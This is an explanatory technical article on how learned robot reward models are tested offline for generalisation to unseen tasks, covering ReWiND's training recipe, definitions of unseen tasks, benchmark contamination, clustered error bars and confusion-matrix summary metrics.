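# Testing whether a robot reward model generalises to unseen tasks

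## What a robot reward model is and why it is tested before training

A robot reward model is a learned function that takes a video of a robot at work and an instruction in plain language, and returns a score for how well the task is going. Researchers use it to train a policy, the program that chooses the robot's actions, on tasks for which nobody has written a scoring rule. The model is most useful on tasks that were not in its training data, but nobody yet knows how good its scores are on those tasks. Researchers therefore test it offline, on recorded videos, before any robot learns from it.

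### What reinforcement learning needs from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The robot makes an attempt, the attempt earns numbers called rewards, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever earned more. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write the goal as finding the policy π that maximises

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

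where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The task itself appears nowhere in this formula except through r_t. If hovering near a cup earns as much as lifting it, a perfectly good algorithm will produce a robot that hovers near cups.

The simplest reward is 1 for success and 0 for anything else. It is hard to cheat, but it is also hard to learn from, because an untrained policy almost never succeeds and a long run of zeros gives the algorithm no basis for preferring one action over another. A success signal at the end does not distinguish an action that helps from one that changes nothing or undoes earlier work (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*).

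Scoring partial progress, rather than only success or failure, helps even when the score arrives only once per attempt. Lee and colleagues tested this on three simulated manipulation tasks. They trained a vision-language model (a network that takes images or video along with text) to predict one of three things from a full video: success or failure, progress as a number between 0 and 1, or progress in five steps. Policies trained on either progress score did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true reward, while those trained on the predicted success label did clearly worse.

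### Why hand-written rewards run out

People usually write graded rewards by hand, as code. Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *RoboCLIP* that a useful reward for lifting an object would be proportional to its height above the ground, which is hard to obtain without full knowledge of the scene. The code can read this height directly from a simulator, but on a real table it has to be measured from camera images, and each new task has its own measurement problem.

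Writing rewards is hard work even in simulation. Many experiments on reward models use Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 manipulation tasks for one simulated arm. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark's designers wrote a reward for picking up an object and placing it somewhere (reach, grasp, carry), then modified it for each other task. For plain reaching, they kept only the reaching part. A second set of rewards later replaced the first. For pick-and-place, the old reward ran from slightly below zero to about 1,200, and the new one runs from 0 to 10. PaCo, an algorithm for learning many tasks at once, reached a success rate of 26.2% on a set of ten tasks with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new ones.

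Even with complete access to the state of the simulated world, people needed two attempts to write rewards for the fifty tasks, and a fifty-first would have no reward until someone wrote one. *Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes this manual work as laborious and error-prone, and notes that it starts again with each task.

### What goes in and what comes out

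A language-conditioned reward model replaces the fifty functions with one. In the notation of Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, it is

$$\hat r_t = R_\psi(o_{1:t},\, z)$$

Here o_{1:t} is the video from the first frame to frame t, z is the instruction, ψ is the network's learned weights, and r̂_t is the score at frame t. To train a policy on a new task, one keeps ψ fixed and changes the instruction.

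The input is a stretch of video because a single picture often cannot show whether the robot has done the task. A pot, for example, looks much the same before and after stirring. The video includes only the frames so far, so the model can score an attempt while it is still under way. Some models score single frames, wait until the end to give one grade, or do both.

Most recent models aim to predict progress, a score from 0 (not started) to 1 (done). Training them requires correct progress values to learn from. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gets these without manual labelling by defining progress at frame t of an expert's T-frame recording as t/T. At frame 4 of 16, for example, the task counts as a quarter done.

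Using the elapsed fraction of a recording as the progress label is a convention that assumes a lot. If a person steering the robot spends half the recording lining up the gripper, the label reaches 0.5 before any object has moved. The convention is tolerable for demonstrations because the person completed the task without much hesitation. It breaks down for failed attempts because the last frame does not show a finished task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, describe progress labels for failures as ill-defined and costly to annotate, because progress in a failed attempt may go up and down.

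### How ReWiND trains its reward model

ReWiND's recipe deserves a close look, because the three standard tests line up with its parts almost one for one.

In the Meta-World experiments, the training data include five demonstrations of each of 20 tasks in the target environment. A selection from Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot recordings, adds about 356,000 trajectories with about 59,000 distinct task descriptions. A language model also writes extra phrasings of each target-environment instruction. Two frozen, ready-made networks turn the images and the instruction into vectors, and training changes only a small transformer on top of them.

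The first part of the loss deals with matched and mismatched pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R_\psi(o_{1:t},z)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_\psi(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t},z)^2$$

The score at every frame should equal the fraction of the video that has elapsed if the video shows the instructed task. If the video comes from an unrelated recording (o^other), the score should be zero throughout, however well the robot is doing the other task.

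Suppose a demonstration has four frames, so the targets are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A model that returns 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 has a summed squared error of 0.035. For a mismatched video, the target is 0 at every frame, so returning 0.1 each time adds 0.04, for a total of 0.075. If the model ignores the instruction and gives the mismatched video the same rising scores as the demonstration, that video adds 1.51 instead, and the total is about twenty times as large.

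Training on mismatched pairs of videos and instructions seems to push the model strongly towards following the instruction, but how strongly depends on how often mismatches occur. ReWiND makes 20% of its training pairs mismatched. On ordinary forward-playing videos, a model that could judge elapsed time but ignored the instruction would minimise squared error by predicting the average target, 0.8 × t/T. Its scores would be a little low but would still rise steadily, which is a good reason to test instruction-following separately from whether scores rise.

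The second part of the loss deals with failure, which demonstrations by definition do not contain. ReWiND manufactures it by playing part of a video backwards. The training code picks a random frame i, cuts off everything after it, and appends the preceding k frames in reverse order:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rewind}}=\sum_{t=1}^{i}\Big(R_\psi(o_{1:t},z)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(R_\psi([o_{1:i},o_{i-1:i-t}],z)-\frac{i-t}{T}\Big)^2$$

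The score should rise as before up to frame i, then fall as the video runs in reverse. With T = 10, i = 6 and k = 3, the model gets frames 1 to 6 followed by 5, 4 and 3, and its targets are 0.1 up to 0.6, then 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If the gripper closes on a cup at frame 6, the result looks roughly like a robot that grasped the cup and then lost it. The training objective is the sum of the two losses. During training, each video has an 80% chance of being rewound. In a tenth of the rewound videos, only the last three frames run backwards, to imitate attempts that almost succeed.

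ReWiND also marks the position of only the first frame. A transformer needs some information about frame order to tell pulling from pushing, but if every frame were numbered, it could estimate progress from the numbers and ignore the images.

Zhang and colleagues concede that some of the rewound videos used to imitate failure are physically implausible, but they expect no harm because a real robot will never produce those sequences. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) raise a different worry in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. A real dropped object falls forwards in time, so a model may learn that backward playback scores low without learning what a drop looks like. The recipe also includes few wrong-object failures, in which the robot does the instructed action to something the instruction did not name. Mismatched pairs cover those only when two training tasks happen to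 share an action but involve different objects.

### The models that recur

Eight reward models come up again and again in work on these tests.

- LIV is the oldest kind, a similarity score. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, trained a shared space for images and text on videos of people in kitchens, and the reward is how close a frame lies to the instruction. LIV-FT is the same model after further training on demonstrations from the target environment.
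- RoboCLIP also measures similarity, between the instruction and a whole video, and gives its reward once, at the end. Its network learned from clips of human activities and never from robots.
- Video-Language Critic, or VLC, learns to match videos with captions, with an added penalty whenever the score drops from one frame to the next in a successful video.
- GVL, the method of Ma, Hejna and colleagues, trains nothing. It hands a vision-language model the frames in shuffled order and asks for a completion percentage for each, since with frames in their natural order such models tend to return a rising line whatever happens.
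- ReWiND is the progress model described above.
- RoboReward fine-tunes a vision-language model to grade a finished attempt from 1 to 5.
- Robometer predicts t/T progress and success, and also learns from comparisons of two videos, which lets it use failed attempts without progress labels. Its training set has more than a million trajectories.
- TOPReward, from Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, is training-free as well. It presents a vision-language model with the claim that the video completes the task, and uses the log-probability of the answer "True" as the reward.

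### Why not just train a policy and see?

Training a policy on a reward and counting its successes is a poor first test of the reward, even though it is the obvious one and measures what people ultimately care about.

One reason to test a reward model before training is that comparing reward models by policy learning takes a lot of time and computation. In Meta-World, ReWiND's team trained on eight unseen tasks with three random seeds each, for 100,000 steps a run, or 24 runs and 2.4 million steps per reward model. On their real two-armed robot, 50,000 steps took about an hour per task, with a person standing by to reset the scene. Scoring recorded videos takes only a pass through the network, and the same recordings can be reused for every later candidate. Policy learning becomes impractical as a test for a model meant to work across hundreds of tasks and many kinds of robot, and Ma, Hejna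 and colleagues add that the person testing may not have access to many of the robots.

The other reason to test the reward model first is that the result of training a policy is hard to interpret. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) points out that when a policy turns out badly, the experimenter cannot tell whether the reward was bad or the learning algorithm failed to optimise a good one. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) makes the same point and adds that running such policies can be dangerous where safety matters. With the old Meta-World rewards, PaCo reached 26.2% but Soft Modularization, another algorithm, reached 71.4%, so an experimenter who had tried only PaCo might have blamed the rewards for the whole shortfall.

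ReWiND's experiments have the same difficulty in two forms. First, its authors found on the real robot that a policy's success before any training on the new task strongly indicated how well it would learn, and that the reward did not correct a policy that confidently did the wrong task. They attributed this to a constraint that kept the policy close to its starting behaviour, and to the time it takes to unlearn bad behaviour. Second, during training on a new task, the policy learns from a success bonus as well as from the reward model, with success judged by a human supervisor or the simulator. In Meta-World the bonus is 200, while the progress score is at most about 1 per step and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. Robohub's *Teaching robot policies without new demonstrations* (2025), by two of ReWiND's authors, lists removing this outside success signal as future work.

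One could compare the learned reward directly with the true one, without training a policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* offers a distance for this, called EPIC. But the comparison requires the true reward, and *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out that people learn rewards when they cannot write the true one down.

### Three questions to ask of recorded videos

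The offline tests have no true reward to compare against, so they use known facts about a recording: which instruction it belongs to, when each frame occurred, and how the attempt ended.

The video-language confusion matrix pairs every task's video with every task's instruction and tests whether the matching pairs get the highest rewards. Demo alignment tests whether the reward rises over time in a successful demonstration. Rollout ranking uses rollouts, which are recordings of a policy's own attempts, and tests whether rewards increase from failed to near-miss to successful attempts at the same task.

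All three ideas had precedents. RoboCLIP included a confusion matrix for Meta-World, and GVL introduced value-order correlation, the common name for demo alignment. ReWiND's contribution in 2025 was to use all three together on tasks the reward model had not seen, along with a check on rephrased instructions. Robometer adopted the same three kinds of test a year later.

The first two tests need only successful demonstrations, which are plentiful in public robot datasets. The ranking test is harder to run because it also needs failed attempts, which those datasets mostly lack. ReWiND therefore had to train a separate policy from scratch on each test task and save its attempts from different points in training.

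## What counts as an unseen task

The three offline tests can use any recordings, including ones from a reward model's own training set. They measure generalisation only if the tasks are new to the model, and researchers use "unseen" for very different degrees of novelty.

### A definition with an "or" in it

Zhang and colleagues follow earlier work on robot policies and call a task unseen if it meets any one of three conditions: it needs a new sequence of actions, the distribution of images has changed, or it needs a new instruction.

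A task therefore counts as unseen even if it meets only the weakest condition. For example, if the training data show a robot closing a door under the instruction "close the door", the same robot closing the same door under "shut the door" is an unseen task under this definition. If the language network already treats the two sentences as near-synonyms, the reward model has almost nothing to generalise. ReWiND sensibly uses this pair of phrasings only to check robustness to rewording.

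If a model has been trained only on videos of robots opening doors and the new task is to close one, an open door now marks the start of the task instead of the end. ReWiND's training makes closing harder to score correctly, because a rewound door-opening video shows a door swinging shut while the target scores fall. The model has to use the verb in the task description to tell which outcome to reward.

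New instructions can also be hard. One of ReWiND's real-robot tasks is to put the "fruit-colored object" in the box, which requires the model to identify that object. Two other tasks from the same experiment meet the definition because the scene has changed. Their instructions, "open the red trash bin" and "put the orange cup on the red plate", both appear word for word in the list of 20 tasks for which the team recorded demonstrations, but the new versions add clutter around the bin and place the plate further away.

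For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues split each data source by its original task descriptions, so that no description appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The same robots, rooms and cameras can appear in all three. Splitting by wording also means that two different descriptions of the same task count as separate tasks. The source datasets contain typing errors such as "palce dishes in the dish rack", so in principle the misspelt and correct versions could end up in different sets.

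*RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for models that score robot progress, instead keeps the task goals and changes either the robot or the surroundings, with 500 surface materials, up to 20 irrelevant objects and 13 lighting set-ups. For a model trained on the standard versions, every changed version would be an unseen task under ReWiND's second condition but not under RoboReward's rule.

### Seventeen neighbours in Meta-World

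ReWiND's main tests use 20 training tasks, with five scripted demonstrations each, and 17 test tasks. The authors picked both sets by hand and say in a footnote that they chose the test tasks for sharing at least some characteristic with a training task. The close similarity is clear from the task names alone. The other 13 of Meta-World's 50 tasks are in neither set.

| What changes | Test task (nearest training task) |
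|---|---|
| The action is reversed | Door-Close (Door-Open), Window-Close (Window-Open), Faucet-Close (Faucet-Open), Door-Lock (Door-Unlock), Coffee-Push (Coffee-Pull) |
| A wall appears or disappears | Reach-Wall (Reach), Pick-Place-Wall (Pick-Place), Button-Press-Wall (Button-Press), Button-Press-Topdown (Button-Press-Topdown-Wall) |
| The direction or orientation differs | Push-Back (Push), Plate-Slide-Side (Plate-Slide), Plate-Slide-Back (Plate-Slide-Back-Side), Handle-Pull (Handle-Pull-Side), Handle-Press-Side (Handle-Press) |
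| Something else | Coffee-Button (Coffee-Pull), Soccer, Sweep-Into |

In 15 of the 17 cases, the name differs from a training task's name by a single word. The rows are probably not equally hard for a reward model. A policy may need a new path around a wall, but a pressed button looks much the same with or without the wall. Reversing an action, by contrast, swaps the start and the finish. An average over all 17 tasks doesn't show this difference.

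The simulated arm and the camera position never change, so this split tests new tasks in familiar surroundings. That fits ReWiND's intended use fairly well, since somebody records 15 to 20 tasks on one tabletop and then wants the robot to learn more tasks there. Results from this split are weak evidence for a claim about robots in general.

"Unseen" here also means absent from the target environment's demonstrations. ReWiND trains on Open X-Embodiment as well, and some of those recordings may show the same task on another robot. ReWiND also tests a version trained without that data, which is the cleaner experiment. That version scored lower than the full model but still beat the competing models on demo alignment and rollout ranking.

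For policy training they narrowed the 17 tasks to eight, chosen because the starting policy already behaved reasonably on them.

### Fifteen and five on the real robot

ReWiND's real-robot data come from a pair of Koch arms. Zhang and colleagues trained the reward model on 15 tasks, with five demonstrations each, and held out five other tasks. They describe the held-out tasks as random and irrelevant to the training tasks.

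The paper's task list makes the second description hard to accept. In separate tasks, the robot opens a green, blue or red bin, throws a banana into the green, blue or red bin, or puts an orange, red or blue cup on the red plate. Of the 20 tasks, all but folding the blue towel share their action with at least one other and differ only in an object, a colour or a side. The paper does not identify the five held-out tasks, but a random draw from this list would very probably include some that are nearly identical to training tasks.

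### Robometer's new rooms and new robots

Robometer (Liang et al.) argues that earlier large reward models, including ReWiND and RoboReward, were tested mainly on held-out parts of their training datasets, with familiar arms, camera angles or scenes. Liang et al. therefore built two test sets and kept the familiar material separate from the rest.

RBM-EVAL-ID is the in-distribution set, meaning that it resembles the training data. It has 25,726 trajectories: 14,398 from Open X-Embodiment, 7,227 from a simulated set called RACER, 3,950 from the LIBERO simulator and 151 from Meta-World. The Meta-World part consists of ReWiND's 17 test tasks. ReWiND calls these tasks unseen, while Robometer, which shares some of its authors, calls them in-distribution. Both labels are defensible, because Robometer trained on ReWiND's 20 training tasks, which use the same arm and camera, but not on the 17 test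 tasks.

RBM-EVAL-OOD is the out-of-distribution set. The team recorded it at three universities and reports 976 trajectories across six embodiments (five robots and human hands). Three of the six, including the Trossen and SO-101 arms, are absent from Robometer's training data. The tasks include folding a towel, unzipping a pencil case, stirring a pot and putting bread in an oven. One part replicates ReWiND's 20 Koch tasks and adds failed and suboptimal attempts.

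The size of the set is a little uncertain. *RynnValue* (2026), which introduces a later reward model and tests it on RBM-EVAL-OOD, repeats the figure of 976. The breakdown in *Robometer*'s appendix adds up to 571 trajectories and five robots, while the public release, *rbm-1m-ood-eval*, contains 1,160 videos from 11 sources, six of them marked for evaluation. Different ways of counting camera views and human videos might explain the differences, but *Robometer* does not reconcile the numbers. Anyone comparing two scores on RBM-EVAL-OOD should check that they cover the same videos.

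Of the 571 trajectories in the breakdown, 328 come from Franka arms, which were common in Robometer's training data. The headline averages weight the six parts equally, so 30 SO-101 trajectories count as much as 304 from the Franka at MIT.

The RBM-EVAL-OOD recordings are guaranteed to be absent from every model's training data, but the tasks are not shown to be. Towel-folding and moving bananas are ordinary jobs for a research robot, and a training set of a million trajectories could easily contain them. RBM-EVAL-OOD therefore tests mostly ordinary tasks in unfamiliar rooms. ReWiND's Meta-World split does test unfamiliar tasks, but in a familiar setting, so neither set isolates the hardest case, an unfamiliar task in an unfamiliar room.

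### How unseen tasks get seen

Nobody outside the companies knows which videos commercial models were trained on. Liang and colleagues list the training data of GVL and TOPReward as unknown, because both methods query an off-the-shelf vision-language model. Some of the same doubt applies to Robometer and RoboReward, because both start from Qwen3-VL, another off-the-shelf model.

RoboReward's benchmark is quite exposed to this problem because most of its sources belong to Open X-Embodiment, which has been public since 2023. Lee and colleagues used the benchmark to rank 22 models, including several versions of GPT-5 and Gemini. If a model was trained on the Open X-Embodiment videos, its training data would include the kitchens used in the benchmark, though not necessarily the grades, which the team made later.

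Recording new videos solves the problem only until someone publishes them. RBM-EVAL-OOD is now free to download, and all 1,160 of its videos are in a split named "train", so developers of later models could train on them by accident.

Shared scenes and cameras are a subtler threat, because a model can learn patterns that are specific to a laboratory and have nothing to do with the task. Robometer reports that most people who operate robots stop recording only after the arm has partly or fully returned to its resting position. The arm's return is then a sign that the task is nearly over, whatever the task was. Robometer corrects the labels for this delay, but the videos still show the arm returning. Videos recorded for a new instruction in the same laboratory will usually contain the same cue.

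The last threat comes from how researchers choose between versions of the model. Zhang and colleagues write in their appendix that they used the five held-out real-robot tasks both for their offline scores and for "validating various design choices". Although the model never trained on these tasks, the researchers looked at its results on them when making those choices.

Suppose ten designs each have a true score of 0.70, and noise in the test typically shifts each measured score by 0.05. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the ten measured scores will be about 0.78 on average. The extra 0.08 is due to luck and would disappear on new tasks.

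The authors fixed the rates of rewinding and mismatching after small early experiments and did not tune them further, which limits the problem in one respect. Robometer has the problem too. It used RBM-EVAL-OOD itself to compare two ways of training on preferences. One ranked attempts about twice as well as the other, a gap too large to be luck, but choices based on smaller gaps on the same set would deserve less trust.

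### Counting tasks instead of videos

ReWiND's Meta-World test has 17 tasks with five demonstrations each, for a total of 85 videos. Error bars should not treat these as 85 independent results, because a model that cannot recognise a faucet being closed will probably get all five faucet videos wrong. The real-robot videos are even less independent, because ReWiND counts two camera views of the same demonstration as separate videos.

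A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent results that a clustered sample is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)c}$$

Here n is the number of scores, m is the number per task, and c is the correlation between scores from the same task. With c = 0.5, ReWiND's 85 videos are equivalent to about 28 independent ones. *D&A* (2026), which introduces another reward method, reports 560 scored pairs from 14 tasks, with up to four recordings of each task and ten phrasings of each instruction. At the same correlation, those 560 pairs are equivalent to about 27 independent ones. As c approaches 1, the effective number of scores falls to the number of tasks.

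One remedy is to resample whole tasks. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a robustness benchmark for robot policies, has 500 episodes from ten tasks in each condition. It draws ten tasks at random with replacement, keeps all 50 episodes of each drawn task together, recomputes the score, and repeats this 5,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting scores. The paper warns that such intervals may be unreliable with only ten tasks. *VLA-Retain* (2026) resamples 40 families of related tasks in the same way, and notes that the interval leaves out the variation from retraining the model with a different random seed.

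The next table shows roughly what a given number of tasks can establish. The 52-task row matches the number of tasks in RRM-Bench-1K, the benchmark in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. The margin assumes an illustrative standard deviation of 0.25 in scores across tasks. The third column gives the number of tasks on which one model must beat another to reach the 5% significance threshold in a two-sided sign test. The last column gives the highest true failure rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a model passes every task.

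| Tasks | Margin on the average score | Wins needed | Failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.31 | not possible | 45% |
| 17 | ±0.13 | 13 | 16% |
| 52 | ±0.07 | 34 | 6% |

Five tasks can reveal a severe failure or a very large advantage, but little else. If two models are equally good, there is still a one-in-sixteen chance that one of them will win all five. Seventeen tasks can separate a clearly better model from a worse one, but not two models whose scores differ by a few hundredths. Testing both models on the same tasks makes the comparison more reliable because differences in difficulty cancel out.

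These figures are also generous because they treat the tasks as independent random draws. ReWiND's 17 tasks include two door tasks, two coffee-machine tasks and two button tasks, and grouping them all by the object the robot handles leaves about 12 families. ReWiND also chose each task for its resemblance to something in training, so even a perfect result would apply only to tasks with that resemblance and would not give a failure rate for others.

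## Matching videos to instructions with a confusion matrix

A policy told to open a door should earn little reward for pressing a button, even if it presses the button well. The video-language confusion matrix checks this on recorded videos. The tester takes n tasks, each with an instruction and at least one video of a successful attempt, and scores every video against every instruction. With videos as rows and instructions as columns, the cell R_ij holds the reward for the video of task i under the instruction for task j, so the correct pairings lie on the diagonal.

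If the diagonal cells are clearly the highest, the reward depends on both the video and the instruction. Rewards would be the same across each video's row if they didn't depend on the instruction, and the same down each instruction's column if they didn't depend on the video.

Each row uses a single video, so differences in score along it show how the model responds to the wording of the instruction. Down a column, the instruction stays fixed while the behaviour changes, as happens when a policy is learning.

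### What goes in each cell

Most reward models return a score at every frame, but each cell of the confusion matrix holds one number. The usual choices are the final score and the average over the video, which can give different results. Suppose a four-frame video shows a door opening, and a good progress model returns 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 under "open the door". Under "close the door", the model might return 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 for the same video, because the door starts nearly closed and ends fully open. The final scores are 1 and 0, which separates the two instructions perfectly, while the averages are 0.625 and 0.375, a gap of only 0.25.

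The average isn't necessarily worse than the final score, because a policy trained the way ReWiND trains one collects a reward at every step, and the average is closer to what it would earn. Chen and colleagues use the final score, both for their own method, TOPReward, and for Robometer. *ARS* (2026), which introduces another reward system, uses a stricter rule for wrong-object tests. It compares the final progress under the right instruction with the highest progress reached at any point under the wrong one, so it catches peaks that have passed by the last frame, which final scores alone would miss. One trained model, R²VLM, scored −0.050, which means that on average its peaks under wrong instructions were higher than its final scores under right ones.

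Rescaling can also ruin a matrix. Chen and colleagues rescale each video's scores for progress curves so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, but they used the raw scores for the matrix. If they had rescaled first, any video whose score peaked at the end would have received a 1 under every instruction.

With only one video per task, an awkward grasp or a blocked camera can distort a whole row of the matrix. Zhang and colleagues average over all five of their videos for each Meta-World task.

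### Three ways to summarise the matrix

The simplest summary is the fraction of rows in which the right instruction gets the highest reward:

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[R_{ii}>R_{ij}\ \text{for all } j\neq i\big]$$

A depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or taking its logarithm leaves A unchanged. The drawback is that a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 0.9.

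Liang and colleagues report a column-normalised diagonal mean for Robometer:

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{R_{jj}}{\sum_{i}R_{ij}}$$

The score is the fraction of each instruction's total reward that goes to the matching video, averaged over all instructions. With n videos, one per instruction, a model that ignores either the video or the instruction scores exactly 1/n.

TOPReward's diagonal mass starts by converting the scores to positive weights W_ij. Chen and colleagues then apply Sinkhorn normalisation: divide each row by its sum, divide each column by its sum, and repeat until every row and every column adds up to 1. The result is

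$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_{ii},\qquad P_{ij}=u_i\,W_{ij}\,v_j$$

where u_i and v_j are the multipliers that make the sums come out right. Chance is again 1/n.

Here is a small example with three tasks.

| Video | "Open the door" | "Close the door" | "Press the button" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door opening | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Door closing | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Button press | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

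The right instruction has the highest score in all three rows. The columns add up to 1.6, 1.6 and 0.7, so the diagonal entries make up 0.50, 0.56 and 0.71 of their columns, with a mean of 0.59. The diagonal mass is 0.61 when the scores themselves are used as weights.

Adding 0.5 to every cell leaves the diagonal cell the largest in every row, by the same margins, but the shares fall to 0.42, 0.45 and 0.45, and their mean to 0.44. Chance is 0.33, so the model loses more than half of its lead over chance. If every episode had the same length, the change would not harm a policy, because the policy would receive the extra 0.5 whatever it did.

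A different change is harmful. Suppose the model scores both door videos at a tenth of their old values, perhaps because the door is badly lit. Under "open the door", the door-opening video now scores 0.08 and the button-press video scores 0.10, so a policy told to open the door would get more reward for pressing the button.

| Scores | Rows won | Columns won | Column-normalised mean | Diagonal mass |
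|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 added to every cell | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Door videos cut to a tenth | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

This fault doesn't change the row wins, because the order within each row stays the same. It doesn't change the diagonal mass either, because Sinkhorn normalisation cancels any factor that multiplies a whole row. The column-normalised mean drops only slightly, and less than it did for the harmless change. The number of columns won shows the fault clearly, so it is worth computing for any model meant to train a policy.

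### What the three papers found

Zhang and colleagues drew matrices for the 17 unseen and 20 training tasks in Meta-World, and for the five unseen and 15 training tasks on the Koch arms. They judged ReWiND's diagonal the clearest in all four sets. In Meta-World, the version of ReWiND trained without Open X-Embodiment data also did well. LIV-FT had a strong diagonal on the Meta-World training tasks, but with less contrast.

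These results are reported only as shaded grids. A reader can see a dark diagonal but can't tell whether the matching pair scored highest in 17 rows or 14, or put an error bar on the difference between two models. Zhang and colleagues credit the good result without Open X-Embodiment to the frozen image and language networks and to marking only the first frame's position. That is plausible, but when they removed components one at a time, they measured the effect on other tests, not on the matrix.

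The comparison also favours ReWiND, VLC and LIV-FT because, unlike the other three models, they had trained on demonstrations from the same setting.

Liang and colleagues ran the test on tasks sampled at random from RBM-EVAL-OOD, their set of new recordings from unfamiliar rooms. They found that Robometer had the largest contrast between the diagonal and the other cells. They print the column-normalised mean with each matrix, but they argue from how the matrices look. They attribute Robometer's result partly to training on videos paired with another task's instruction.

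Chen and colleagues give numbers in the text for a matrix of 20 tasks. The last column below converts them into ratios that are easier to read. If all the wrong pairings had equal weight, a diagonal mass of M would mean each right pairing weighs 19M/(1 − M) times as much as each wrong one.

| Model | Diagonal mass | Right pairing's weight relative to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| TOPReward on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.420 | 13.8 |
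| TOPReward on Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.376 | 11.4 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.149 | 3.3 |
| Chance | 0.05 | 1 |

Robometer's diagonal mean of 0.149 means that a correct pairing gets about three times the weight of a wrong one, even though the score looks close to failure on a scale that runs to 1. In a matrix of five tasks, the same ratio would give 0.45, so diagonal means from matrices of different sizes can't be compared directly.

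TOPReward still leads by a wide margin, even though it is training-free. The larger Qwen model did slightly worse than the smaller one.

### Why the two papers disagree about Robometer

Robometer's matrix is the most diagonal in its own paper but far less diagonal than TOPReward's in the TOPReward paper. Each team found its own method best, which is a reason to be a little wary of both results, but differences between the set-ups could also reverse the ranking without either team having made a mistake.

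The two matrices use different videos. Chen and colleagues use ManiRewardBench, their own collection of 130 real-world tasks recorded on several kinds of robot arm. They do not name the 20 tasks in the matrix, but two parts of the benchmark have exactly 20 tasks each, one recorded with a single YAM arm and the other with two. If the matrix comes from one of those parts, every video shows the same type of robot, and the model has to look at what the robot is doing. A random sample from RBM-EVAL-OOD can mix several robots and laboratories, in which case the setting alone rules out many of the wrong instructions. If the guess about the 20 tasks is right, TOPReward's matrix would be the harder test.

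The models' outputs are also on different scales. TOPReward produces log-probabilities, which have a maximum of zero and no lower limit, while Robometer's scores run from 0 to 1. On 150 successful recordings from the benchmark's LeRobot set, Chen and colleagues found that TOPReward's log-probabilities averaged −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks. The gap of 3.36 corresponds to a probability about 29 times as high with the right instruction.

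No summary based on shares works for both kinds of score without adjustment. Suppose a 20-task matrix had −1.68 in every diagonal cell and −5.04 everywhere else. The diagonal score would be the highest in every row and column, yet the column-normalised mean would be 0.017, well below chance, because the highest score makes up the smallest share of each column's negative total.

The scores therefore have to be made positive first. Chen and colleagues write only that they convert the scores to positive weights, but do not say how. Taking exponentials would suit TOPReward, since that recovers the original probability. For Robometer on 20 tasks, however, even a perfect matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, would then reach a diagonal mass of only 0.125. Robometer's reported 0.149 is higher, so they probably used a different conversion.

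The choice of conversion can matter as much as the choice of model. In the three-task example above, the diagonal mass is 0.61 using the scores themselves, 0.44 using their exponentials, and 0.92 using the exponentials of ten times the scores.

Each team had to run the other's model, and small differences in setup can lower a model's score. Chen and colleagues report that putting TOPReward's question inside a chat template cut its demo alignment on Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.945 to 0.500, averaged over three sets of recordings. A comparison that used the chat template would make TOPReward look much weaker than it is.

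So the two results are compatible, and neither shows which model follows instructions better in general. Row and column wins for both models on both sets of videos would be much more informative, because they don't depend on how anyone converts the scores.

### Wrong instructions that are too easy to reject

A confusion matrix is a demanding test only if its mismatched videos and instructions are hard to tell apart. If one video shows a towel and another shows a pencil case, a model can reject the wrong instruction by identifying the object on the table, without recognising what the robot does to it.

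A model could score well on ReWiND's 17 unseen tasks by recognising objects alone. Going by their names, five pairs of tasks share an object (a door, a coffee machine, a button, a handle or a plate), and the other seven tasks each have their own. Only 10 of the 272 wrong pairings of video and instruction would then involve the right object. If a model gave 1 whenever the named object was in view and 0 otherwise, the correct pairing would get all of its column's total reward for the seven single tasks and half for the other ten. The column-normalised mean would be 0.71, compared with 0.06 for chance, even though the model could not distinguish pushing, pulling and closing. Some of the seven tasks may use similar objects, which would lower the 0.71 somewhat.

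The split between training and test tasks makes this worse because it separates opening from closing the same door, window or faucet, so neither Meta-World matrix compares the two. The two door rows in the worked example are the hard part of that matrix, and ReWiND's unseen matrix has no pair quite like them. The nearest is probably Handle-Pull and Handle-Press-Side. A single matrix of all 37 tasks would have included the missing comparisons without extra recordings.

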